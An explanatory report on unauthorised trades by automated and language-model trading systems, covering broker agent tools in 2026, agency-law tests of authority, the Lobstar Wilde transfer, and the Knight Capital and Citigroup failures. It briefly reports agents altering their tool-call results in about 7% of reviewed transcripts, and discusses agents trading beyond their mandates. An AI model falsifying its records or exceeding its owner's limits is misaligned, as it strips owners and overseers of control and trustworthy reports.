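# Unauthorised Trades by Automated Trading Systems in Volatile Markets

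## How automated trading works

An automated trading system is software that decides on or sends orders to buy and sell financial instruments without a person approving each one. Banks and funds have run such systems for decades. In 2026 several retail brokers and crypto exchanges opened their platforms to a newer kind, the trading agent, in which a language model (the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude) chooses or proposes the orders. The account owner or firm sets a mandate that defines the permitted instruments, sizes, risks and purposes. An unauthorised trade is an executed trade outside that mandate, whether or not it makes money. Software can make one in a fraction of a second, and its cost depends on the type of order, market conditions and how much borrowed money funds the position.

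### From signal to position

Suppose a fund's software compares a company's share price with its earnings and finds the share cheap. This finding is called a signal, and the software turns it into a parent order to buy 50,000 shares today. Sending the whole order at once would push the price up, so an execution algorithm splits it into child orders of, say, 200 shares and spreads them over the day. Each child order goes to a broker, a firm with access to the market, which checks it and passes it to a venue, such as an exchange, where buyers' and sellers' orders meet. When the venue matches the child order with a seller, the fund has a fill, and a message reporting it returns by the same route. The fills add up to the fund's position.

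The software has to track how many shares it has bought, how many are on order and how many it has yet to order. At noon it may have bought 22,000 shares, with 400 more on order at the venue and 27,600 still to send. The fund's exposure, the amount that can gain or lose value as prices move, already covers 22,400 shares, because the open orders can fill at any moment. If fill messages arrive late or go missing, the count is wrong, and a program that relies on it may keep buying. The fund can cancel only orders that have not filled. Unless the venue annuls the trade, which is rare, the fund can undo a fill only by trading in the opposite direction, at whatever price the market then offers.

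### Orders, liquidity and volatility

A venue keeps unfilled orders in an order book, a list of bids to buy and offers to sell, sorted by price. A market order trades immediately against the best prices in the book. A limit order sets the worst price its sender will accept and stays in the book until someone trades against it. A stop order becomes a market order when the price reaches a trigger. Investors use stop orders to get out of a falling position.

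The price of a market order depends on the orders already in the book. If sellers offer 300 shares at $20.01, 500 at $20.02 and 1,000 at $20.05, a market order to buy 1,000 shares takes all of the first two offers and 200 shares of the third, at an average of about $20.02. If the book instead holds 100 shares at $20.01, 100 at $20.40 and 800 at $21.50, the average price for the same order is $21.24. Only the first book is liquid, meaning that a buyer can trade a useful amount quickly without moving the price much.

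Volatility is how widely prices swing, and traders usually measure it as the standard deviation of returns over some period. It matters most for stop orders. If an investor sets a stop at $18 and the share closes at $18.50 but opens the next morning at $15, the order sells near $15, because the stop price triggers the sale but does not guarantee the sale price.

### Borrowed money and forced sales

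A trader who owns a share is said to be long, and if they bought it for $20, the most they can lose is $20. A short seller borrows a share, sells it and must later buy it back to return it. The short seller's potential loss is unlimited because there is no limit to how high the share's price can rise.

Leverage is trading with more money than one has. Wang and Saxena (2026) note in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, a study of options-trading agents, that the US rule Regulation T limits initial leverage on stock to 2:1. An investor with $10,000 can therefore borrow another $10,000 and buy $20,000 of shares. A 10% fall in the shares then costs the investor $2,000, or 20% of their own money. The investor's stake serves as margin, the collateral for the loan. If the broker requires the stake to stay above 25% of the position's value, the investor reaches that limit when the shares are worth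 $13,333, because subtracting the $10,000 loan leaves a stake of $3,333.

Below that line, the broker can demand more money or sell the shares itself, which is called forced liquidation. If the shares open one morning at $8,000, the sale does not cover the loan, and the investor still owes $2,000. Futures are contracts to buy or sell later at a price agreed now. They often need a much smaller deposit than shares, and crypto exchanges liquidate futures positions automatically. An unauthorised purchase usually draws on the same margin as the rest of the account, so it can force the sale of positions that the owner did authorise.

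### Options

A call option gives its buyer the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike, on or before a set date. A put gives its buyer the right to sell at the strike. Standard US contracts cover 100 shares. The buyer pays a premium and can lose no more than that.

The seller of an option keeps the premium and must trade at the strike price if the buyer exercises the option. Someone who sells a put may have to buy worthless shares at the strike, so the loss can reach the strike minus the premium. Someone who sells a call without owning the shares may have to buy them at the market price, which has no upper limit. Options sold without an offsetting position are called uncovered.

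A spread caps the loss on an option sold by pairing it with an option bought. In Wang and Saxena's example, a trader sells a put with a strike of $100, buys one with a strike of $95 and collects $1 a share on the pair. The most the trader can lose is the $5 between the strikes less the $1 collected, which is $4 a share or $400 per contract. Without the $95 put, the maximum loss at the same $1 premium is $9,900. Both positions are bets that the share will not fall, so a check of only the trade's direction or the number of contracts sold would approve either one.

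Option prices also depend on implied volatility, the size of future price swings that the current premium reflects. Implied volatility tends to rise before a scheduled announcement and drop afterwards. Wang and Saxena give the example of a 30-day call bought at 80% implied volatility, with its strike at the current share price. If implied volatility then falls to 25%, the buyer loses money even if the share has risen, unless it has risen by more than 8.7%.

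### Fixed rules, learned models and language-model agents

The oldest automated systems follow rules a programmer wrote. An execution algorithm may split a large order into equal parts and send them at equal intervals, or follow the usual pattern of trading volume through the day. An engineer can read the code and work out what orders it will send, although faults can go unnoticed for years.

In a learned model, a computer fits the rule to past data. The model typically outputs a prediction, such as tomorrow's return on a share, and a separate program with fixed rules turns it into orders. Because no person wrote the prediction rule, it is hard to know how the model will behave on data unlike its training data.

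A language-model agent automates more of the trading process. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, describes a loop of perception, memory, reasoning and execution. The agent reads prices, news and account balances, retrieves records of earlier trades, writes out its reasoning and issues an order, and the result feeds into the next round. By the survey's criteria, only 80 of the 185 studies had a system that issues tradable actions and evaluated it in a backtest, a simulation or a live market.

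Part of such an agent's mandate is often a sentence of ordinary English. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a help page from the US retail broker, suggests telling an agent to buy $100 of a stock every time the price drops 2% or more in one day. This instruction doesn't specify whether a 6% fall in one day counts once or three times, or when the buying should stop. A programmer would have to settle both points before the code could run, but with an agent, the model that reads the sentence settles them, perhaps differently on different days.

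The European Union's 2014 directive on markets in financial instruments, MiFID II, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm "automatically determines individual parameters of orders" with limited or no human intervention. The parameters include whether to start the order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it after submission. The definition applies however the algorithm reaches its choice, so it covers both a time-slicing program and an agent that picks a quantity and sends the order. The directive excludes software that only routes orders to venues, confirms orders or processes finished trades. In this report, "automated trading system" includes routers, because a faulty router can still flood a market with unwanted orders.

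### What brokers and exchanges opened to agents in 2026

Most of the new connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic. The broker publishes a list of functions, called tools, each with a short description. The model reads the list and acts by calling a tool. An early list in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* had one tool that simulated a share order and returned warnings, and another that placed the order.

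The broker can hold an order until the customer approves it, or the trading agent can ask the customer for approval and then send the order itself. Only the broker's hold still works if the agent doesn't ask. Wang and Saxena scored 26 options-trading systems and found 17 that can execute trades with no mandatory human step.

Robinhood (2026) let customers connect their own agents on 27 May, at first only to trade shares. It added options next and then crypto, according to Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading*. Wang and Saxena point out that Robinhood's official sources differ on which options trades agents can make. A support article describes only buying options, while the order tool's documentation also allows spreads and selling options backed by shares or cash already in the account. Neither allows selling uncovered options. A connected agent can read all of the customer's Robinhood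 accounts but can trade only in a dedicated one, with the money the customer puts there. It can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it to.

On 29 September, Robinhood (2026) announced trading agents built into its own app. Customers approve each trade by default but can turn approvals off at any time. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that customers choose among OpenAI and Anthropic models and can limit how much the agent trades at a time. Roberts also wrote that all of the roughly 29 million customers would get access that week, but Robinhood described the agents as "coming soon" and only for eligible US customers.

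The number of agent accounts grew from more than 70,000 in early July, as reported by The Information, to over 150,000 by late September, by Robinhood's count. Robinhood reports that agents use its tools nearly 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per account. Roberts describes this as "transacting", but the figure includes looking up a quote or a balance, so the number of trades must be smaller.

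At tastytrade, a US broker for active traders, an agent can trade shares, options, futures and crypto. According to the developer documentation, *MCP Server*, the agent must submit a dry run before every order. The dry run returns a single-use token that is valid for 60 seconds and tied to the exact details of the order, so an agent cannot test an order for one share and then buy a thousand. By default the server also refuses orders that would use more than $50,000 of buying power. In its announcement of the service, tastytrade wrote that the account owner must confirm every trade, but the developer documentation does not support this. Its disclosures provide for "automated or unattended trading", and the same agent requests and uses the token. The token shows that the order matches the dry run, but a person need not have seen either. The agent can also trade uncovered options if the account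 has permission for them. The sample questions in the announcement include one about the margin on another short strangle, which is an uncovered call and an uncovered put sold together.

Alpaca, a US broker whose customers often trade through their own software, had its server running before 2026. Its November 2025 documentation lists tools that place share, crypto and option orders, and one that closes every position in the account. The documentation describes no confirmation step and advises customers to review orders on their dashboard "before or after submitting trades". However, the server starts in simulated trading, and a setting must be changed before it can trade with real money. Alpaca's brokerage also rejects uncovered options at every permission level, as Wang and Saxena note. An agent there faces fewer checks than at tastytrade but cannot incur the worst kind of option loss.

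The crypto exchange Gemini, which is unrelated to Google's model of the same name, opened to agents in April. Gemini (2026) said that an agent could do anything a customer's own program could do through its trading interface, and gave the example of an order to sell bitcoin when the price reaches $100,000. Gemini's *Build an agent* advises developers to have the agent restate the order and ask the customer to confirm it at the point of execution, but describes no check by the exchange that would stop an agent built without that step.

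Binance, another crypto exchange, lets an agent trade coins directly, on margin and in futures, inside a separate sub-account that starts empty. The customer must move money in by hand, and the agent cannot withdraw it to an outside address. Binance states that the customer confirms every trade and transfer first. In the walkthrough, though, the agent restates the order and waits for a yes, and the exchange makes no separate request. The technology site tbreak says users can require approval of each order, which would make approval optional. Interactive Brokers, a large US broker, has a new autonomous mode. The broker's *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* advertises this mode as trading on criteria the customer sets, "without requiring confirmation for each order".

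## What makes a trade unauthorised

An order outside the mandate becomes an unauthorised trade when it fills. Whether a trade is authorised depends on the mandate at that moment, so a later profit or loss does not change its status. The owner can accept an unauthorised trade afterwards, which lawyers call ratification, and is more likely to do so if it has made money.

### Two tests

A trade fails the limit test if it breaks a limit the owner or firm has stated, such as a cap of $5,000 per order. It fails the purpose test if it does not serve what the owner wanted the system to do. FINRA, the US brokerage regulator, covers both failures in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, which warns that agents may exceed a user's "actual or intended scope and authority".

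A computer can apply the limit test. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) separates objective rules, which a program can verify, from subjective ones, which need interpretation. Its example of an objective rule is "never send money to account 183509", and of a subjective one, "never send money to people I don't like". The researchers built a scheme that pays users when an agent breaks an objective rule, and tested it on three sets of agent tasks. It caught at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained any. Many of the misses occurred because the user's permission existed only as a sentence in a conversation. When the researchers changed the software to record permissions and actions as structured data, the figure rose to 79.8%. A clear limit may therefore still be hard to enforce if the owner has mentioned it only in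 a chat.

The purpose test needs a boundary, or owners could disown any losing trade by claiming that they had wanted something else. The law of agency, which governs people (agents) who act on the instructions of others (principals), provides one. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of US common law, an agent has actual authority for an act if the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it. The owner's purpose is therefore what a reasonable reader would infer from the instructions and the circumstances, and wishes the owner never expressed don't count.

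*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) illustrates this with an example. At 3 p.m. a manager tells an assistant to get an urgent document to a city 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant sends it by a $150 courier, although others charge $100 and $75. The manager never approved $150, but the assistant had authority to spend it if the assistant reasonably believed the manager would want the document sent that way. Lawyers call this unspoken part of actual authority implied authority. In a variant from *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), the manager sets a maximum of $100. A $95 courier is then within the assistant's authority even if a $75 one exists, but an assistant who spends $150 may have to repay the extra $50.

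A trade can pass one of the two tests and fail the other. Suppose a customer asks a trading agent to look after the deposit for a house they will buy in the spring, and caps each order at $1,000. The agent puts $40,000 into one biotechnology share through 40 orders. Every order is within the cap, but no reasonable reader would think the instruction allowed this. Now suppose the customer holds $6,000 of a share and wants to sell it all before the company reports its results that evening. With minutes left, the agent sells everything in one order, which does what the customer wanted but breaks the cap.

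Both trades are unauthorised, because a trade must stay within the mandate's limits as well as serve its purposes. Owners set limits to protect themselves when a system misjudges what they want, and a limit cannot do this if the system may set it aside whenever it judges that the purpose requires it. The sale made in time is therefore still unauthorised, although this may seem harsh on the agent and the customer would probably ratify the sale.

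Nobody can list every bad trade in advance, so a simpler test that counted only broken limits would miss some. This is especially true of language models. Desai and Riedl point out that older trading software has a finite set of possible responses, even if the set is too large to test, while a language model can produce any sentence. The purpose test therefore has to cover what the limits leave out, usually after the event, when people can go through the records. According to Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026), a review of brokers' terms, Robinhood's support staff can compare a customer's instruction with what the agent did.

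### Losses, errors, market abuse and rogue trading

If a fund buys a permitted share, in a permitted size, for a permitted reason, and the price then halves, the trade was unprofitable but still authorised. Customers who lose money have a motive to claim that the trade was unauthorised, which is one reason to write limits down before trading starts.

An erroneous trade contains a mistake in its price, size or instrument. Whether it is also unauthorised depends on who made the mistake and what the system could infer from the instructions. Exchanges' rules for annulling clearly erroneous trades depend mainly on how far the price was from the market price. An unauthorised purchase at a normal price does not qualify for annulment under these rules.

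Market abuse covers conduct such as trading on inside information or placing orders to mislead other traders. If a firm instructs its software to do this, the resulting trades are illegal but within the instructions. The owner's permission is no defence because, as Riedl and Desai put it, "The principal's authority never supersedes the law." But if an owner tells an agent only to make money and it manipulates prices to do so, its trades are both abusive and unauthorised, because a reasonable reader would not take that instruction to include crime.

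Rogue trading is unauthorised trading by a person who knows the limits and evades them. Nick Leeson, a trader in the Singapore office of the British bank Barings, was authorised to exploit small price differences between Japanese futures in Singapore and Osaka. That strategy carries little risk, because each purchase has a matching sale. Leeson instead bet on the direction of the Japanese market and hid the losses in an account numbered 88888. He also ran the office that recorded and settled the trades, so nobody independent checked them. The losses came to £827 million, and the bank collapsed in February 1995.

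A faulty program can build a similar position much faster, with no motive and no cover-up. Firms guard against rogue traders by separating trading from record-keeping, watching for odd behaviour and threatening punishment. Leeson went to prison, but the threat of punishment cannot deter software. Separate records still matter because an agent's account of its actions can be false. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, into agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The investigators found that agents had altered the results of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. The owner of a trading agent should therefore get the list of trades from the broker, not the agent.

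### Hard cases

Suppose an investor who wants 100 shares types 1,000, and the software buys 1,000. The investor didn't intend the trade, but the software could act only on the typed number. If 1,000 shares is an ordinary order for that account, the trade is authorised and the mistake is the investor's. If the order would cost ten times the money in the account, a reasonable recipient would check first, and the claim to authority is much weaker. When the person typing is a firm's employee, authority also depends on what the firm allows that employee to trade. An order far beyond those limits, such as the one a Citigroup trader mistyped in 2022, produces unauthorised trades even if the software does exactly what the trader entered.

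A price change can also push a position over its cap without the agent trading. Suppose an agent with a $10,000 cap on each stock buys 100 shares at $90, and the price rises to $120. The position is now worth $12,000, but the purchase was authorised because it was within the mandate when it filled. Buying even one more share would be unauthorised. Whether the agent must sell depends on how the owner wrote the cap. "Never buy more than $10,000 of any stock" does not require a sale, while "never hold more than $10,000" does. The distinction is more urgent for a short seller, because the price rise that pushes the position over its cap also causes a loss.

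Stop orders cause complaints because many investors mistake the trigger price for a guaranteed price. In the earlier example, where a stop at $18 sold near $15, the sale is authorised because the investor asked to sell at the market price once the share fell to $18. The investor might instead have told an agent never to risk more than $2 a share, and the agent might have bought at $20 and used the stop to comply. The sale would still be proper, since it ends the risk, but the original purchase would be doubtful because a stop could not guarantee that limit.

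The spread described earlier, with a sold put at a strike of $100 and a bought put at $95, can lose at most $400 per contract. If an agent sends the two legs as separate orders, the sale may fill while the protective purchase does not. The account then holds an uncovered put, on which it can lose $9,700 if the put sold for $3 a share. A limit on the maximum loss would catch this. Even without one, the trade fails the purpose test, because the owner agreed to a small, capped risk and got one about 24 times as large. The sale is unauthorised from the moment it fills alone, unless the owner has accepted a gap between the legs. This is true even if the agent meant to complete the spread a second later, because in a fast market the protective put can become too expensive in that time.

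The hardest case is an instrument that the owner neither listed nor forbade. Suppose an investor tells an agent to put $5,000 into clean energy. An ordinary fund of solar and wind companies is surely within the implied authority. A fund that uses borrowed money to triple each day's gains and losses is probably outside it, and so is a crypto token with "solar" in its name, but the instruction doesn't explicitly exclude either. A human adviser would have a sense of what such clients usually want. FINRA warns that AI agents lack this tacit knowledge. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping agent that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, including taxes and fees. Its user probably never thought to set a maximum price for eggs. An owner can avoid the problem with a closed list, under which the agent may trade only the instruments named. The limit test is then enough to determine whether the agent was allowed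 to trade an instrument, but the agent will miss some good trades that the owner didn't think to list.

A mandate can also lapse without anyone withdrawing it. Under the American Law Institute's rules, actual authority ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree. For example, Robinhood's help page includes an instruction to buy $100 of a stock whenever it drops 2% or more in a day. If a company admits that its accounts are fraudulent and its stock falls by half, a human agent following this instruction would be expected to stop and ask. A fixed program would buy, and a language model might do either. In an abnormal market, a trade can therefore follow the instruction literally but fall outside the mandate, and the owner may not have time to object.

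### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

In February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away all its holdings of a crypto token while trying to make a small gift. Its owner, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, described the incident in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash. Pash had given the agent a crypto wallet with $50,000, an account on X and access to trading protocols. Strangers then created a memecoin, a token whose price depends almost entirely on popularity, named it after the agent and sent the agent 5% of the supply. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged for money online.

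The agent's session then crashed because of an overlong tool name, and Pash had to start a new one. The agent read its old messages and resumed the habit, but the new session had no record of the tokens that strangers had given the agent. On 22 February a user asked for 4 SOL, about $320 in Solana's cryptocurrency, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 of its token and checked the balance only afterwards. It mistook the full balance of 52 million tokens for the new purchase and sent them all. ForkLog (2026) reports a different theory from an X user, that the agent meant to send about 52,000 tokens and got the amount wrong by a factor of 1,000. The explanation based on the lost session is more credible because Pash could see the agent's records.

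Reports of the value differ mainly because the token's price rose after the transfer. The agent's post that day, Sikder's (2026) *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* and ForkLog all put the tokens' value at the time of the transfer at about $250,000. ForkLog adds that they were worth $440,000 when its article was written. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* gives $441,000 as the value at the time of the transfer, but this is probably the later value, since it conflicts with the agent's post. The tokens were worth almost $550,000 by the time SolanaFloor published.

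All of these figures are the number of tokens multiplied by the latest price, and nobody could have sold 5% of the supply at that price. The recipient sold everything within about fifteen minutes and got around $40,000, because the sale drove the price down. So the agent gave away tokens worth $250,000 on paper and perhaps a sixth of that in cash.

The gift was a transfer, not a trade, because the agent got nothing in exchange. The only trade was the $300 purchase, which fitted the agent's habits. The two tests still apply to the gift, and it passes the limit test because Pash's account mentions no cap on gifts. SolanaFloor reports that Pash believed developers should shape an agent's motivations rather than tell it what not to do.

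The purpose test is hard to apply here because the sources give two different purposes. On X, Pash had given the agent the goal of turning $50,000 into $1 million and told it to make no mistakes, which leaves little room for gifts of any size. In the later essay, Pash describes telling the agent to be itself and have fun. Pash also knew about the small gifts, found them amusing, and told the agent after the crash that it was free to carry on. Under agency law, such conduct can give implied authority for gifts of a few hundred dollars. It does not give authority to send the whole holding, which the agent had not meant to do. A cap of $500 per payment, enforced outside the agent, would have stopped the transfer without anyone having to work out what Pash or the agent had intended.

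### Why an unauthorised trade can still bind the owner

Pash had no practical way to get the tokens back. Owners often can't recover what an unauthorised trade gave away, because the counterparty usually knows nothing about the mandate and the law of agency protects them through apparent authority.

Suppose a fund tells a broker that a certain trader deals on its behalf, but privately limits the trader to $1 million per trade. The trader then buys $5 million of shares. The trader had no actual authority for the purchase, but it still binds the fund because the fund's own statement led the broker to reasonably believe the trader had authority. According to Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024), actual authority depends on the agent's belief and apparent authority on the third party's. Either belief must trace back to the principal. A stranger who phones the broker and claims to trade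 for the fund therefore cannot bind it. The US Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.6 Apparent Agency* states that apparent agency "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent".

On an exchange, buyers and sellers rarely know who is behind an order. The American Law Institute's text also covers hidden principals, who cannot rely on private instructions that give the agent less authority than an outsider would reasonably have expected had the principal been known. Without such rules, an owner could keep every unauthorised trade that made money and cancel every one that lost by producing a private limit, leaving the other side with the losses of a system it could neither see nor control. The owner chose the agent and set its limits, so it is fairer for the owner to bear the loss and then claim against the agent.

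These rules were written for people. Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency law, states that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, and the American Law Institute's definition requires the agent to consent to the role. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that principals who want to escape liability usually argue either that no agency relationship existed or that the agent exceeded its authority. Denying agency rarely helps the owner of a trading program, because if software cannot be an agent, its order is most naturally the owner's own act, sent from the owner's account with the owner's credentials. Courts have been reluctant to undo such trades. In *Quoine v B2C2*, Singapore's highest court held a crypto platform liable for reversing trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price.

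An owner can sue a human trader who ignores a limit, but a program has no money to repay. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent's apparent authority can continue after its actual authority ends, until it is no longer reasonable for a third party to believe the agent is authorised. Similarly, an owner who tells a trading program to stop must also cancel its access at the broker, which will otherwise keep accepting its orders as the owner's.

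## Faults that sent unwanted orders at Knight Capital and Citigroup

On 1 August 2012 a program at Knight Capital, a US broker, bought and sold billions of dollars of shares that it had not been instructed to trade. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup typed a number into the wrong field, and a program followed the mistaken instruction and sold $1.4 billion of shares. Regulators published detailed findings on both cases.

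### The eighth server

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its main systems, a router called SMARS, split parent orders into child orders and sent them to trading venues. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm, traces the failure to a change in this router.

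Knight wrote new code so that SMARS could take part in a program for retail investors' orders, which the New York Stock Exchange was about to start on 1 August. The firm intended this code to replace an old function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. The new code reused Power Peg's flag, a marker on an order that switches a function on. A flagged order would go to the New York program if the server had the new code, but would start Power Peg if the server had only the old code.

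By then Power Peg was defective. It had originally counted the shares its child orders traded and stopped when the count reached the size of the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would keep sending child orders if anything switched it on, but the fault had no effect on trading for seven years.

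Technicians installed the new code in stages from 27 July 2012, but one technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody noticed, because Knight did not require a second technician to check the work.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, SMARS processed some orders for early trading, and an internal system sent a group of employees 97 e-mails before the market opened at 9:30. The e-mails identified the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The wording was cryptic, but it referred to a function that Knight had abandoned nine years earlier. Anyone who had investigated the first e-mail would have had almost an hour and a half to find the missed server before the opening.

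### Forty-five minutes of trading

When the market opened, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg. If a customer wanted 500 shares, the server kept sending child orders even after it had bought 500. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent order was complete but did not pass this information to SMARS.

In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to more than 4 million executions, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. This averages nearly 19,000 executions per parent order and almost 1,500 per second. The SEC (2013) describes the 4 million as orders in its press release but as executions in its formal findings. Once a customer's order had been filled, any further fills were unauthorised because they exceeded the quantity ordered and served neither Knight's purposes nor the customer's.

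Knight ended up with net long positions of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and net short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. Holding long and short positions of similar size normally protects a firm against moves in the whole market, but it did not protect Knight from the effect of its own orders on prices. In 75 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than 20% of the volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. In 37 of those, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight's trades were over half of the volume.

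Once the orders stopped, Knight had to trade out of the positions at worse prices because its own orders had moved the market. Popper (2012) reported in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* that the runaway purchases had pushed up many stocks, and that the losses appeared to come from selling those shares back at lower prices. Short positions can cause similar losses, because a firm that drives a price down by selling may have to pay more to buy the shares back.

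Knight first estimated its loss at $440 million, well above its $289 million of revenue in the previous quarter. The SEC later put the loss at more than $460 million, or about $10.2 million for each minute of runaway trading. This is an average and includes the cost of closing the positions afterwards, so stopping ten minutes earlier would not necessarily have saved $102 million. The loss was about 7% of the combined $6.65 billion of long and short positions. Knight's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, and in July 2013 its parent company merged with another trading firm, GETCO.

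Knight's orders also moved prices for other investors, some of whom got worse prices than they otherwise would have, while others got better ones. *SEC* (2012), a bulletin from the law firm CMS, quotes Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, as crediting new circuit breakers with limiting the impact by halting trading in individual stocks whose prices had swung sharply.

### Limits that stopped nothing

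Knight checked orders for errors in several systems, but only before they reached the SMARS router, where the fault was. It did not compare the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, which would have shown millions going out for 212 coming in. SMARS did limit the gap between an order's limit price and the market price to 9.5%, but this cap did not apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the opening, for the exchange's opening auction.

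The surplus shares went into an internal account called the 33 Account, which held fills that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account's gross position, which adds long and short positions together. The positions Knight built up that morning were more than 3,300 times this limit. At their average rate of growth over the 45 minutes, they would have passed the limit in less than a second.

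Knight had not linked the limit to any control that could stop orders, so SMARS kept trading. One of the firm's trading groups did have strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded set limits on profit and loss.

Knight otherwise relied on people watching a screen. Its main risk monitor, PMON, showed positions only after the trades had taken place. Senior staff saw large positions building up in the 33 Account when the market opened, but PMON sent no automatic alerts and did not display the account's limit, so they had to know it already. PMON also lagged when trading volume was high, which made its reports inaccurate. The 33 Account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

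Knight had no procedures for an incident like this. Its technology team looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market, and made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it. Undoing the latest change is a common response when new software fails, and it often works, but this code had kept flagged orders away from Power Peg. Once it was removed, further orders started Power Peg on those seven servers as well.

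Disconnecting SMARS would have stopped the trades before anyone understood the cause. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without it, they would have had to decide on the spot whether to interrupt a large part of the firm's business. The positions kept growing while staff tried to diagnose the fault.

The SEC also found that having a second person check the installation could have averted the events of 1 August. That is probably true, but such a check would have prevented only this fault or one like it. An automatic stop tied to the firm's total exposure would have limited the damage from any fault in the router. Knight already had reason to consider one after October 2011, when a trading desk kept using weekend test data after the market opened on Monday and its automated price quotes cost the firm nearly $7.5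 million. Knight fixed that system but did not broadly review whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The case was the SEC's first under its market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of their access to trading venues.

### Fifty-eight million in the wrong field

The Citigroup case began on a UK bank holiday, when London's stock market was closed but most other European markets were open. A request to sell 24,800 futures contracts on the MSCI World, a global share index, left the bank's London trading arm exposed to a fall in share prices. A trader planned to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of this risk. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority describes what happened next.

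A spreadsheet tool that could have worked out the list of shares was unavailable, so the trader entered the sale directly into the desk's order system, PTE. PTE accepted either a dollar value or a quantity, meaning the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field. One unit was worth more than $7,600, so PTE created a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion in total.

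The trader then checked the size, but a missing price hid the mistake. The field the trader looked at multiplied the quantity by the index price from an outside data feed. The feed was unavailable, so the software used a default price of -1 and the field showed -58,000,000, which looked right for a $58 million sale. If the software had left the field blank, the trader would have had to look at another one, and several fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

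At 08:56 a pop-up window appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisor of banks, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft blocks, which a trader could override. The window offered two options, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader chose to override without reading the full list.

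One of the soft blocks applied to baskets worth more than $100 million in total. Its message could have revealed the error, but because of the missing price, it showed only that the system could not find the total. The trader would also have had to scroll to the bottom of the list to see the message.

Traders on this desk had learned to expect such windows. In November 2020 one of them closed a price-limit warning that turned out to matter, and explained that the pop-up often appeared because of problems with market data. That August, Citigroup's internal auditors had found that nobody was checking whether traders in the region had good reason to override soft blocks in PTE. People learn to dismiss a warning that is usually a false alarm, so the trader's choice in 2022 was predictable.

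The trader then clicked "OK" in a final confirmation window, which is harder to excuse because the window showed the correct total of the remaining orders, about $196 billion.

### The missing block

By then, PTE's hard blocks, which applied to any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares, had stopped $248 billion of the basket. Most of the 349 orders were below both limits, and PTE had no hard block on the value of a whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had a $4 billion block of that kind since May 2013. The same block in London would have cancelled the entire sale.

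The remaining orders went to Citigroup's algorithmic trading system, CitiSmart, which refused seven of them because of missing data and markets closed for the holiday. This brought the amount blocked to $255 billion and left $189 billion for the algorithm to sell. The FCA gives these figures for each stage:

| Stage | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mistyped entry created | 349 | $444 billion |
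| Hard blocks in PTE stopped | 58 | $248 billion |
| CitiSmart refused | 7 | $7 billion |
| Algorithm received | 284 | $189 billion |
| Controls suspended during the sale | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Citigroup sold | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The algorithm spread each order over the day in line with the usual pattern of trading volume. This pace protected Citigroup more than the hard blocks did, because the algorithm sold in 14 minutes less than 1% of what it had received before the trader cancelled. It still sold about $100 million of shares a minute, equal to the entire intended sale of $58 million every 35 seconds.

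Other controls in CitiSmart suspended most of the orders while the sale was under way. One of them was meant to suspend an order once the share's price had moved too far from its level when the order arrived. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since. At 15%, the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The Prudential Regulation Authority concluded that the old threshold would have made the sale significantly smaller.

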